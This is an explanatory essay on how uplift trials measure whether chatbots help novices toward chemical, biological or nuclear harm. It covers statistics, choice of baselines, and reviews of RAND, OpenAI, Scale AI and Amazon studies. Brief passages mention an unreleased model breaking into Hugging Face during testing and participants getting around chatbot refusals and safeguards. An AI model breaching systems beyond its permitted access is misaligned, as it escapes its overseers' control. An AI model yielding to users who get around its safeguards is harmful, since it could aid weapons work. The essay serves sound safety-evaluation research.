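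Knowing more about the participants can narrow the limits, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains for the general case. Suppose half the people in the example have some training, and the tool lowers their success rate from 20% to 10% while raising everyone else's from zero to 40%. The overall rates are still 10% and 25%. Nobody without training could have succeeded unaided, so the tool enabled all the successes in that half, which are 20% of all participants. Successes among the trained can add at most another 5%. The range for the share enabled therefore shrinks from 15–25% to 20–25%, and we also learn that the tool made some trained people fail who would have succeeded without it.

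### Necessary causes and the "but for" test

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, originally from 2000) gives the general mathematics and defines three quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a success with the tool would have been a failure without it, which is 60% to 100% in the example. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that someone who failed without the tool would have succeeded with it, here about 17% to 28%. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of Colins, 15% to 25%. Tian and Pearl report that the limits on these quantities are sharp, meaning they can't be narrowed without stronger assumptions or more data.

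The first quantity corresponds to the "but for" test in law, under which a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In many civil cases, the claimant must show that this link is more probable than not. If an exposure more than doubles the risk, 1 − 1/RR is above 50%, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubled risk as the criterion for responsibility. They call the rule conservative because the formula gives only a lower limit on the probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smokers with lung cancer, also warns that a risk ratio below 2 does not rule out causation. If a tool raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, at least a third of the successes with the tool, and possibly all of them, would not have happened without it.

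Courts may also count help that only saved time as a cause. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat something as a cause if, without it, the outcome would not have happened or would have happened later. Under that definition, the chatbot was a cause of Marta's success as well as Colin's, because she would have succeeded later without it.

All these limits apply to people who were given the tool at random, but real users choose it. Tian and Pearl show how much that can matter with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the usual formula puts the lower limit on the probability of necessity at 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. At the trial's rate of 1.4%, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken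 the drug. The patients who avoided it account for all 28 of those deaths, so the two who took it and died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. But people who seek out a chatbot for a dangerous project may differ from university recruits in ways that change the answer, and a trial that includes only the recruits can't measure that difference.

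### Ratios, differences and scores

A rise in the success rate from 1% to 2.5% has the same risk ratio as a rise from 10% to 25%. This ratio means that at least 60% of the successes with the tool depended on it in both cases. The number of successes the tool adds depends on the difference between the rates. Among 1,000 people who try, the first rise adds 15 successes and the second adds 150. Readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference if they know the two success rates.

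The risk ratio can mislead when many or none of the control group succeed. If half succeed, the ratio can't exceed 2, however good the tool is. If none succeed, any success in the AI group makes the ratio infinite, even though the control group's true success rate may not be zero. When none of n people succeed, the data are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. For a control group of 30, that is 10%, so some of the people who seemed unable to do the task may only have been unlucky.

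Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures). The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but further from 1 than the risk ratio when success is common. An increase from 10% to 25% gives an odds ratio of 3 and a risk ratio of 2.5, while an increase from 50% to 80% gives an odds ratio of 4 and a risk ratio of 1.6.

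In many trials, the task is to write a plan that nobody may carry out, so experts score the plan instead of observing whether it succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a ratio of scores allows comparison between tasks, whether the score measures accuracy, speed or quality. This seems too broad a claim for quality, because the ratio depends on where the scale starts. If a plan's score rises from 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the ratio is 1.5. If the same scale were numbered from 1 to 11, the score would rise from 5 to 7 and the ratio would be 1.4, although the improvement in the plan would be the same.

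More importantly, a plan with a higher score may be no more likely to work. Suppose a plan has five steps, all of which have to work, and experts score each step out of 10. A plan with four steps scored 10 and one scored 0 averages 8 but will fail, while a plan with every step scored 6 has a lower average and might succeed. Raising one step's score from 2 to 4 also makes no difference if the step only works at 8 or higher.

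Gupta and colleagues avoided the averaging problem by asking their experts to estimate the chance of success directly, but nobody could check the estimates. They call the estimates "projective" and say this is unavoidable because nobody can be allowed to carry out such plans. Their results also show how much the quality of advice can differ from uplift. Across the four domains, experts rated 19% to 69% of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's, but only the radiological domain met the study's criteria for material uplift over public tools.

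One of those criteria was that a measure had to rise by at least 10% of its range. For an estimated chance of success, that means 10 percentage points, so a rise from 1% to 8% would not have counted, although it is an eightfold increase. Whether such a rise should count depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success would do, and the trial measured neither.

### What a null result means

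A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference between the groups, may only reflect low statistical power, especially when success is rare. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, a trial with the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power needs about this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen significance threshold and power. For a rise from 10% to 25%, n is about 100 people per group. For a rise from 1% to 2.5%, the same ratio, it is about 1,200. The ability to detect a rise depends mostly on the number of successes. The first trial would produce, on average, 10 successes in one group and 25 in the other, and the second would produce 12 and 30. With only 100 people per group, the second trial would average one success against two or three, a difference that could easily be chance.

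A small trial that finds an effect can also exaggerate it. With 100 people per group and one success in the control group, the difference is significant on a standard test only if the AI group has at least eight successes. A significant result would then suggest at least an eightfold effect when the true effect is 2.5-fold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of this problem and notes that when studies in the social and behavioural sciences are repeated, the effects are typically less than half as large as in the originals.

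Stricter standards require larger trials. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, which raises the number of people needed per group from 100 to about 160. The stricter 0.5% significance threshold in *Principles and Guidelines* requires almost the same increase at 80% power. Meeting both standards would take about 245 per group, or around 3,000 per group to detect the rise from 1% to 2.5%.

The number of people a trial needs also depends on the smallest effect its designers want to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example. A trial with 95% power to detect a rise from 1% to 5% needs about 470 people per group, but it would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2.5%. A null result from that trial would be good evidence against a fivefold increase but weak evidence against a smaller one.

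Designers also have to guess the success rates before they start, and a wrong guess can invalidate the calculation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, planned a laboratory trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group would complete the main sequence of tasks. Only 6.6% did, which left the trial with much less power than intended. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both a cut in the success rate to about a quarter and the 2.5-fold increase in the invented example, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect.

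Confidence intervals matter for positive results too. If 10 of 100 people succeed without the tool and 25 of 100 succeed with it, the interval runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points for the difference and from about 1.3 to 4.9 for the risk ratio. The claim that at least 60% of the successes needed the tool is therefore also an estimate, and the interval for that minimum runs from 21% to 80%. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) deals with how large a study must be to estimate limits like this minimum well.

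To argue that a tool makes little difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this for every null result that a developer wants to present as evidence of safety. These tests can require many participants. If both true success rates are 10%, showing that they differ by less than 5 percentage points takes about 620 people per group at 80% power. The margin also has to suit the baseline, because a 5-point margin would treat a rise from 1% to 5% as too small to matter.

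### Many outcomes and partial progress

Uplift trials tend to measure many outcomes, such as the accuracy and completeness of every step in several kinds of project. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If a tool has no effect and researchers run 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one result is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each one drops from 5% to 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, but it makes real effects harder to detect. In the trial with 100 people per group and true rates of 10% and 25%, the chance of detecting the difference on a single outcome falls from about 80% to 43%.

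Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, and also required a measure to pass both for plans written from scratch with the model and for plans revised with it. This makes false alarms unlikely but means missing more real effects. Vaccaro and colleagues, who worry more about missed dangers than about false alarms, advise using lenient corrections and printing the uncorrected p-values alongside so that readers can judge. Critics of an early OpenAI trial made a similar point about its correction. Printing both corrected and uncorrected p-values seems sensible, since the correction changes only how surprising a result must be before anyone acts on it, not the data.

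Measuring partial progress is another way to learn more from a small trial. If only five people finish, a count of successes doesn't distinguish someone who failed at the last step from someone who never began. Hong and colleagues set a milestone for each task and later divided the tasks into smaller steps, recording how far each person got. They also compared how long people took to finish. These measures can detect help that completion rates miss and show where people get stuck.

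Getting further through a project does not enable people to finish it if a later step is beyond all of them. The AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial tended to get further through the steps, but no more of them completed the main sequence. Hong and colleagues suggest that someone who gets further may well finish given more time, but a longer trial would have to test that prediction.

With so many possible measures, researchers could pick the ones that suit them after seeing the results. Pre-registration prevents this by having them file a dated plan, before collecting data, that names the outcomes and the analysis. Readers can then see which results come from planned tests and which from a later search. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing a single primary outcome in advance and asks researchers who change it to report the original analysis as well. A public plan might itself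 be a hazard when the subject is dangerous, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted archives and have independent experts review the methods before a trial begins.

Because of its trial's results in the radiological domain, Amazon added training and filters before wider release, and then tested the model again against the same thresholds. This is a counterexample to an argument by Romero-Severson and colleagues, who would drop significance tests partly because they think nobody currently needs a clear yes or no from an uplift study.

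## What the comparison group is allowed to use

The uplift a trial measures depends on what its control group may use. Suppose 20% of people with a new chatbot finish a hard project. The table compares that figure with invented success rates for people who have something else instead.

| What the control group has | Its success rate | Risk ratio for the new chatbot | Question the comparison answers |
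|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 1% | 20 | What can the chatbot do for someone who has nothing else? |
| A good library | 4% | 5 | What does it add to books and journals? |
| The internet without AI | 8% | 2.5 | What does it add to the tools people had before chatbots? |
| The internet with AI summaries | 10% | 2 | What does it add to an ordinary search today? |
| A free open-weight model | 14% | 1.4 | What does it add to a model that nobody can withdraw? |
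| Last year's best chatbot | 16% | 1.25 | What did this year's improvement add? |
| A paid expert | 25% | 0.8 | Can it replace a skilled helper? |

All seven ratios describe the same chatbot. At least 60% of its users' successes depended on it if those users would otherwise have had the internet without AI, but that minimum drops to 20% if they would have had last year's chatbot.

Comparing chatbot users with people who have no outside help exaggerates what the chatbot changes, because hardly anyone would attempt a serious project without help. That comparison can still show which steps people cannot work out for themselves. A library might be the right baseline for someone who avoids searching online for fear of leaving traces.

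Researchers more often use the internet as the baseline. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a 100-participant trial whose baseline was "existing resources (i.e., the internet)". Vaccaro and colleagues want control participants to keep search engines, documentation and other common tools, because removing these would make people without AI look less capable than they are. But search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results, so a control group can't have both an ordinary search engine and no AI. Researchers who switch the summaries off measure what AI adds as a whole, while those who leave them on measure what a chatbot adds to the AI that people come across anyway.

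An expert may be a better helper than any chatbot, but experts cost money, and they may refuse to help, or call the police, if they learn what the project is. So a chatbot that is worse than an expert could still make the project possible for Colin, who has no expert to ask. Rules also use experts as a measure of quality. For example, California's SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with certain weapons. That phrase describes how good the help is, not what the person would have had without it.

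The baseline also includes time and supplies. In the Los Alamos pilot, the volunteers without AI mostly managed the laboratory procedure, which left little room for AI to improve on their results. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest adding obstacles that a control group would find hard to diagnose, such as a tight time limit or missing or mislabelled supplies. That would make a trial more sensitive, but the result would then depend on obstacles the researchers chose, and it would apply to real projects only if they run into similar trouble.

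### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 a US nuclear weapons design laboratory in Livermore, California, began testing what trained people could do using only public sources. Few countries had nuclear weapons then, and the "Nth country" meant whichever one might get them next. The laboratory hired physicists, three in all, who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons work, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive. They could use the open literature and computers but no classified information. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it, and the laboratory's specialists told them what the result would have been.

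The physicists chose the harder of two well-known approaches. They had put in about three person-years of work by the time the experiment ended in April 1967, and the laboratory's weapons experts judged the design credible. The government later released the summary report with much of the text blacked out.

In uplift-trial terms, the experiment had a control group but no treatment group. It showed that capable physicists in the 1960s had a chance well above zero of producing a design from public sources, but one team was too few to estimate that chance more precisely. A tool that explained the same physics might have saved the team a year or two without changing the result, as with Marta. Such a tool might have made more difference to people without doctorates, whom the experiment did not test.

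The physicists also had more than public sources, since they were given results that a real Nth country would have had to get by running experiments itself. And they only had to produce a design on paper. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company's models need safeguards, similarly distinguishes basic information about nuclear weapon design, which it describes as public, from the knowledge needed to make a working weapon, which it describes as extensive and classified. It also lists physical barriers, such as access to nuclear material. The experiment is some evidence that secrecy protected the design less than people had hoped, but it did not test the physical barriers.

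### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline compares each new model with what people had at one date, such as the last year before public chatbots, while a moving baseline compares it with whatever people already have when it arrives. The same progress can look very different depending on which baseline is used.

Suppose 5% of people can finish a project using the internet without AI, and each of five successive AI models multiplies the success rate by 1.3. The rate climbs to 6.5%, 8.5%, 11%, 14% and finally 18.6%, which is 3.7 times the original rate. None of the five models would trigger a rule that requires action when a model doubles the previous model's success rate, but the third would trigger a rule that requires action when a model doubles the original 5%.

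Small steps are also much harder to detect. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, a trial needs about 3,800 people per group to detect the first step, from 5% to 6.5%. A trial comparing the fifth model with the internet needs only about 85 per group. A developer that compared each model with its predecessor in trials of a few hundred people could honestly report five null results while the success rate nearly quadrupled.

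Multiplying the five ratios recovers the total, but it also compounds their uncertainty. If each estimate of 1.3 has a confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.7 and the trials are independent, the interval for the product runs from roughly 2 to 7. Together the trials would leave little doubt that the total was well above 1, even though none of them would have shown a clear effect by itself.

The choice of baseline also changes how large the uplift appears. Gupta and colleagues' survey of uplift studies lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from the same evaluation. If both ratios use the same control group, the ratio for Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 as the baseline is only about 1.5.

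A fixed baseline measures AI's total effect and makes results from different years comparable, so it suits a government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger. But even small, free models will eventually exceed any fixed baseline. After that, knowing that another model also exceeds it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release that model.

A moving baseline suits that decision better because it describes the world into which the developer would release the model. Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed the marginal risk framework, allow several reference points, including hypothetical ones. For example, an analyst might compare an open release with offering the same model only through the developer's own service. The researchers warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe, since users can sometimes get around its safeguards.

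Some of the pressure to shift baselines is practical. Vaccaro and colleagues note that models can change from week to week, while a large trial may take months. They propose estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, using a statistical model fitted to earlier trials. The estimate then depends on what the control groups in those trials were allowed to use. If some had AI summaries and others had no AI, the estimate will mix the two baselines.

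### When an equal model is already free

Developers sometimes argue that withholding a model achieves little when people can get an equally good one elsewhere. If a free open-weight model would also take 20% of people to the end of the project, Colin will use that one, and keeping the new chatbot from him changes nothing. The case for including an open-weight model in the baseline is stronger than the case for including a competitor's chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model can stop offering downloads but can't recall the copies people already have, while a company that runs its own chatbot can restrict it at any time.

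The argument depends on the models being equally useful to the person for the task. A free model may need expensive hardware or more skill to set up, and models with similar scores on a general test may not be equally helpful with a particular project. Colin also has to know that the free model exists.

Even when the models really are equal, the argument misses their combined effect. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with either of two equal models. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave the success rate at 20%. But withdrawing both would lower it to 5%, so together the models add 15 percentage points that neither developer counts. A developer that controls only its own release can reasonably include the other model in the baseline, but a regulator with power over both should compare having both models with having neither.

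OpenAI's framework allows a limited form of the argument. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. According to the framework, the last two requirements are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards in response to a less careful developer, but not to that developer's level.

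### How rules write the baseline

The framework compares a model's biological and chemical capability with the tools available at a fixed date. Under version 2, from April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if its help enables people with basic relevant training to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The company also gives 2021 as an example when it explains that the risks it tracks must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. Because 2021 predates the public release of ChatGPT, later chatbots do not raise this baseline.

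Other parts of the framework use other baselines. The framework compares AI that speeds up AI research with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. For cyberattacks, the "High" level applies to a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to larger operations, but the framework gives no date for "existing". It is unclear whether a bottleneck that last year's model already removed still counts. OpenAI fixes the baseline when it classifies a model's biological capability but can let it move when it chooses safeguards.

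OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, repeats the 2021 baseline in the second of three risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tier below it covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines" but does not specify a date. A model could therefore fit both tiers if it added little to a 2026 search engine, with its AI summaries, but a great deal to the tools of 2021.

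These baselines may change soon. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Another model appeared to be nearing the framework's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI said the document no longer fitted the systems it was building and that outside organisations would help revise it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

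California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" partly by what a model might help someone do. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to another company's chatbot or a free open-weight model. The law sets no baseline year, so the baseline moves as people publish more.

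The line is less clear when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, because either the website or the chatbot could count as the source. This question will matter more as AI models write more of the web.

The exclusion also covers only information. A chatbot might look at Colin's failed attempt and work out what went wrong. The general facts may be in a textbook, but the diagnosis of his particular mistake is not, so the exclusion probably would not cover it. An explanation that closely follows a public article, however, might fall under the exclusion no matter how much it helped Colin. The exclusion depends on whether the information is accessible, which is easier to check than whether a particular person would have succeeded without the model.

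New York's RAISE Act also excludes otherwise public information. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a wider problem with capability thresholds. Many refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work, but they often don't specify whether the humans in the comparison can use AI.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

Control participants may not keep to the baseline that researchers chose. They may secretly use a chatbot, have a friend ask one for them, or pick up information from a neighbour in the AI group. This contamination usually makes the tool look weaker than it is, so a safety trial can give false reassurance.

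If a tool raises the success rate from 10% to 25%, and 30% of the control group secretly use it with the same benefit, the control group's success rate rises to 14.5%. The measured difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.5, and the risk ratio from 2.5 to 1.7. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 220 people per group instead of about 100.

Dropping control participants who used AI from the analysis can make the estimate worse. They may be the most determined participants, or the ones who got stuck, and similar people remain in the AI group. A better correction keeps everyone in their assigned group and divides the difference in success rates by the difference in AI use. Here, dividing 10.5 points by 0.7, the gap between 100% and 30% use, gives 15 points again. This method assumes that assignment affects success only by changing whether people use AI, and it estimates the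 effect only for people who follow their assignment. Researchers also need to know who used AI, and people who broke the rules may not admit it.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends monitoring whether participants follow the rules and using the same version of the model throughout a study. Where people work closely together, researchers can assign whole teams or classes to one condition, so that people who help each other have the same access. This reduces leaks between the groups but usually requires more participants, because members of the same team tend to get similar results.

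Monitoring can't remove what people learned from AI before the trial. Someone who spent last year studying with a chatbot brings that knowledge into a control group with no AI, which raises the group's results. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot may have become worse at searching and reading alone, which would lower them. A control group recruited in 2026 can therefore only approximate people in 2021, even if researchers block every AI website. *Principles and Guidelines* cites interviews with 16 experts who have run uplift trials, and shifting user baselines were among the difficulties they described.

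Recruitment causes a further bias, as METR found when many programmers would no longer work without AI. Suppose AI raises success by 30 percentage points for half of the population and by 5 points for the other half, an average of 17.5. If only a third of the first half will join a trial that might deny them AI, but everyone in the second half will, the average gain in the trial will be only about 11 points. Some who do join may give up early if they are assigned to the control group, which would lower that group's success rate and make AI look more helpful than it is.

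Researchers could reduce this problem by giving everyone AI but limiting the control group to last year's model. More people would probably agree to take part, and fewer would have a reason to cheat. But the trial would measure only the improvement since last year's model. To estimate the total effect of AI, researchers would have to multiply that improvement by the result of an older trial whose control group actually worked without AI.

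## Trials with written plans and questions

In many uplift trials, participants either write a plan that experts score or answer questions whose answers the researchers already know. Two of the best-known trials date from January 2024 and tested models from 2023. They are out of date as evidence about current AI, but later researchers still compare their own results with them and try to fix their flaws.

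### Plans by small teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study of whether two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three played the attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of the chatbots. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. RAND tried to give every team a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew LLMs, so most teams knew a good deal more than Colin.

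Eight experts scored the finished plans from 1, for a plan that could not work at all, to 9, for one without flaws. Four of them judged the biology (B) and four the operational side (O). They scored alone at first, then met to hear the lowest and highest scorers explain themselves, and then scored again. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of the two scores:

V = √(B × O)

A plan with scores of 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3 but a viability score of only 2.2. Uneven scores bring the result below the average because an attack needs both halves of the plan.

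On RAND's scale, plans from teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and plans from teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score.

With only twelve teams, the trial's estimate is imprecise. RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues write that their trial could have detected a change of about 1 point, but that is roughly the smallest measured difference that would have been statistically significant. The trial would therefore have missed a true gain of 1 point about half the time. It would have had the usual 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain was at least about 1.4 points, which is large given that the internet-only teams averaged 3.5.

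With so few teams, one team's habits can shift the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise, and its plan scored lowest of the four written without a chatbot. Without that scenario, the chatbot teams' deficit grows from 0.22 points to almost 0.6.

RAND also ran three extra teams in the third scenario. Two had members with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they came last and third from last among all 15 teams. These people were the most like Colin, but no similar team worked without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether having one helped them. The third extra team, whose members were skilled at getting models to answer, scored highest, at 5.24. Judging by its chat logs, the members seem to have owed this to careful reading of academic papers rather than to the chatbot. Only four experts scored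 its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that the choice of team members probably mattered more than access to a chatbot.

One team said that its chatbot "just saves time", while another thought that the chatbot might have slowed it down. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the search engine. The other answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers. RAND therefore tested the models with their safeguards in place, and the result doesn't show what the models could have done without them.

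The data from Mouton and colleagues are too imprecise to support their conclusion that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time, because the results are about as consistent with a modest benefit from using the models as with no benefit. The researchers acknowledge in the same report that their results could not disprove that a risk existed.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

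OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone had up to five hours to work through five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody would end up with a complete plan.

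Experts scored each answer out of 10 without knowing whether it came from the AI group. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, though OpenAI suspected that part of this came from the length of AI-written text, since people don't always write down the details they find on websites. Participants with GPT-4 did not finish faster or rate the tasks as easier.

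OpenAI gave the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. This difference in models, rather than any difference between the people, may explain why the biologists gained more.

OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant, which led to a dispute. The company had compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures in each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students. A Bonferroni correction for these 50 tests would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%. With 25 people in each group, a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a given real difference at the 5% threshold has only about a 25% chance of detecting it at the 0.1% threshold. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would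 have been significant if the company had assessed nothing else.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have made the correction. The correction is meant to stop researchers from trying dozens of comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reporting whichever one looks interesting. This trial had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and a single hypothesis needs no correction. Marcus thought OpenAI had under-reported a danger from its own product, probably by accident.

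However, OpenAI listed five measures without naming a main outcome, so someone who picks total accuracy after seeing the results is also choosing among comparisons, however natural the choice. OpenAI's tests were also one-sided, meaning that they looked only for improvement. A one-sided test at the 5% threshold is as lenient as a two-sided test at 10%, so if the footnote refers to the same kind of test, the standard for "significant" was fairly low. There would have been little to argue about if OpenAI had filed a plan in advance that named total accuracy as its primary outcome.

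Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On all five tasks, more biologists reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and he likened this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent like coin tosses. If luck had put more skilled biologists in the AI group, they would probably have done better on every task. Marcus also cited one task on which 4 of 25 biologists succeeded with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five who succeeded would still be in the AI group about 17% of the time. He also chose this comparison from ten.

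On total accuracy, though, Marcus has the better case. Total accuracy is the measure closest to the question OpenAI set out to answer, and OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm. But a significant gain in accuracy would not show that GPT-4 had enabled anyone. Only a score of 10 meant that an answer included every key step, and on four of the five tasks hardly anyone in either group scored 9 or 10. OpenAI treated 8 as the level of concern, admitted it did not know what size of gain would matter, and called for research on that question.

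### Novices, experts and models on their own

The next large trial used much better models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for them, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten of the novices, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical training and could program, and each usually did one long task, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The AI group could switch between several models from 2025, and the control group had web search with the AI summaries turned off.

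Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. The 4.16 figure seems to be an odds ratio, because Zhang and colleagues label its interval that way and the odds of a correct answer roughly quadruple when accuracy rises from 5% to 17% or 18%. By either measure the gain was large, and far larger than in the trials of 2023 models, though novices with AI still got more than four in five questions wrong.

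The strict marking explains part of the low scores. Many questions asked participants to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes would turn each wrong answer into the right one. The AI group also came closer by this measure, so its gain did not depend on the marking rule.

The effect of AI varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on a test about human pathogens rose from 10% to 41% with AI, and the average score on one coding task rose from 17% to 78%. On the long virology problems, however, the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, which is no real difference. For those problems, Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on. They suspect that, as a result, participants had to read the right source but didn't have to find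 it. If so, the models may have helped on the other tasks largely by finding and sorting information, and a knowledgeable librarian might have helped the control group close much of the gap. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology problems, and models sometimes refused to help with them.

Human experts' scores were available for four of the task sets, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them. The novices scored 41% to the experts' 31% on the pathogen test, and 28% to 22% on a virology test. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, with 33% to the novices' 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, with no AI and no colleagues to ask, while the novices could take far longer. With more time, the experts might well have outscored them. The scores do show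 that a novice with AI and plenty of time, like Colin, can match a hurried specialist on hard written questions.

More surprisingly, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as novices with AI. On another set, AI alone scored 61% and novices with AI scored 42%. A person who copied the best model's answers would have outscored most participants.

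One explanation is that novices could not tell when a model was right. About 83% of those with AI tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Someone without the relevant training may reject a correct answer or choose the weaker of two models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the humans, because nobody knew beforehand which model would do best on a given task set.

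Novices with AI clearly outscored the best model alone on only one set, a collection of very hard questions from many fields called Humanity's Last Exam. They scored 28%, compared with 21% for the model. But this advantage may not be real, because a few participants had found some of the questions posted online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for that set early to limit the effect.

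Participants were also overconfident. When members of the AI group said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the control group. AI made confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but people with AI were also confident more often. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a multiple-choice test could lead to weeks of misdirected work in a project.

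Zhang and colleagues were struck that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards, and took this as evidence that the safeguards barely work. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post that its writer drafted with the help of chatbots, reasonably objects that most of the task sets were so harmless that they were unlikely to trigger a safeguard, so participants may have shown no difficulty because they never encountered one.

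Another weakness is that much of the evidence comes from just ten people. Each answered many questions, which measures those ten well but gives little information about how much novices differ from one another. Some participants had worked as testers of language models, so they had experience getting useful answers from AI even though they were novices in biology.

### Creating a plan and revising one

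The largest of the four trials again used written plans. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published it in July 2026 and tested an unreleased model in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. They invited more than 7,000 people and accepted those with a little relevant training, typically one university course but no finished degree. They set no minimum level of training for the nuclear domain.

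The paper gives the number of participants as 527, but the group sizes in its results add up to 531, a difference of less than 1% that could not change any finding. By either count, the trial was far bigger than earlier ones. In their survey of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues list Anthropic's 2025 planning trial with eight to ten people in each group. The paper reports 67 experts, while its panel sizes add up to 78 because most of the radiological experts also served on the nuclear panel.

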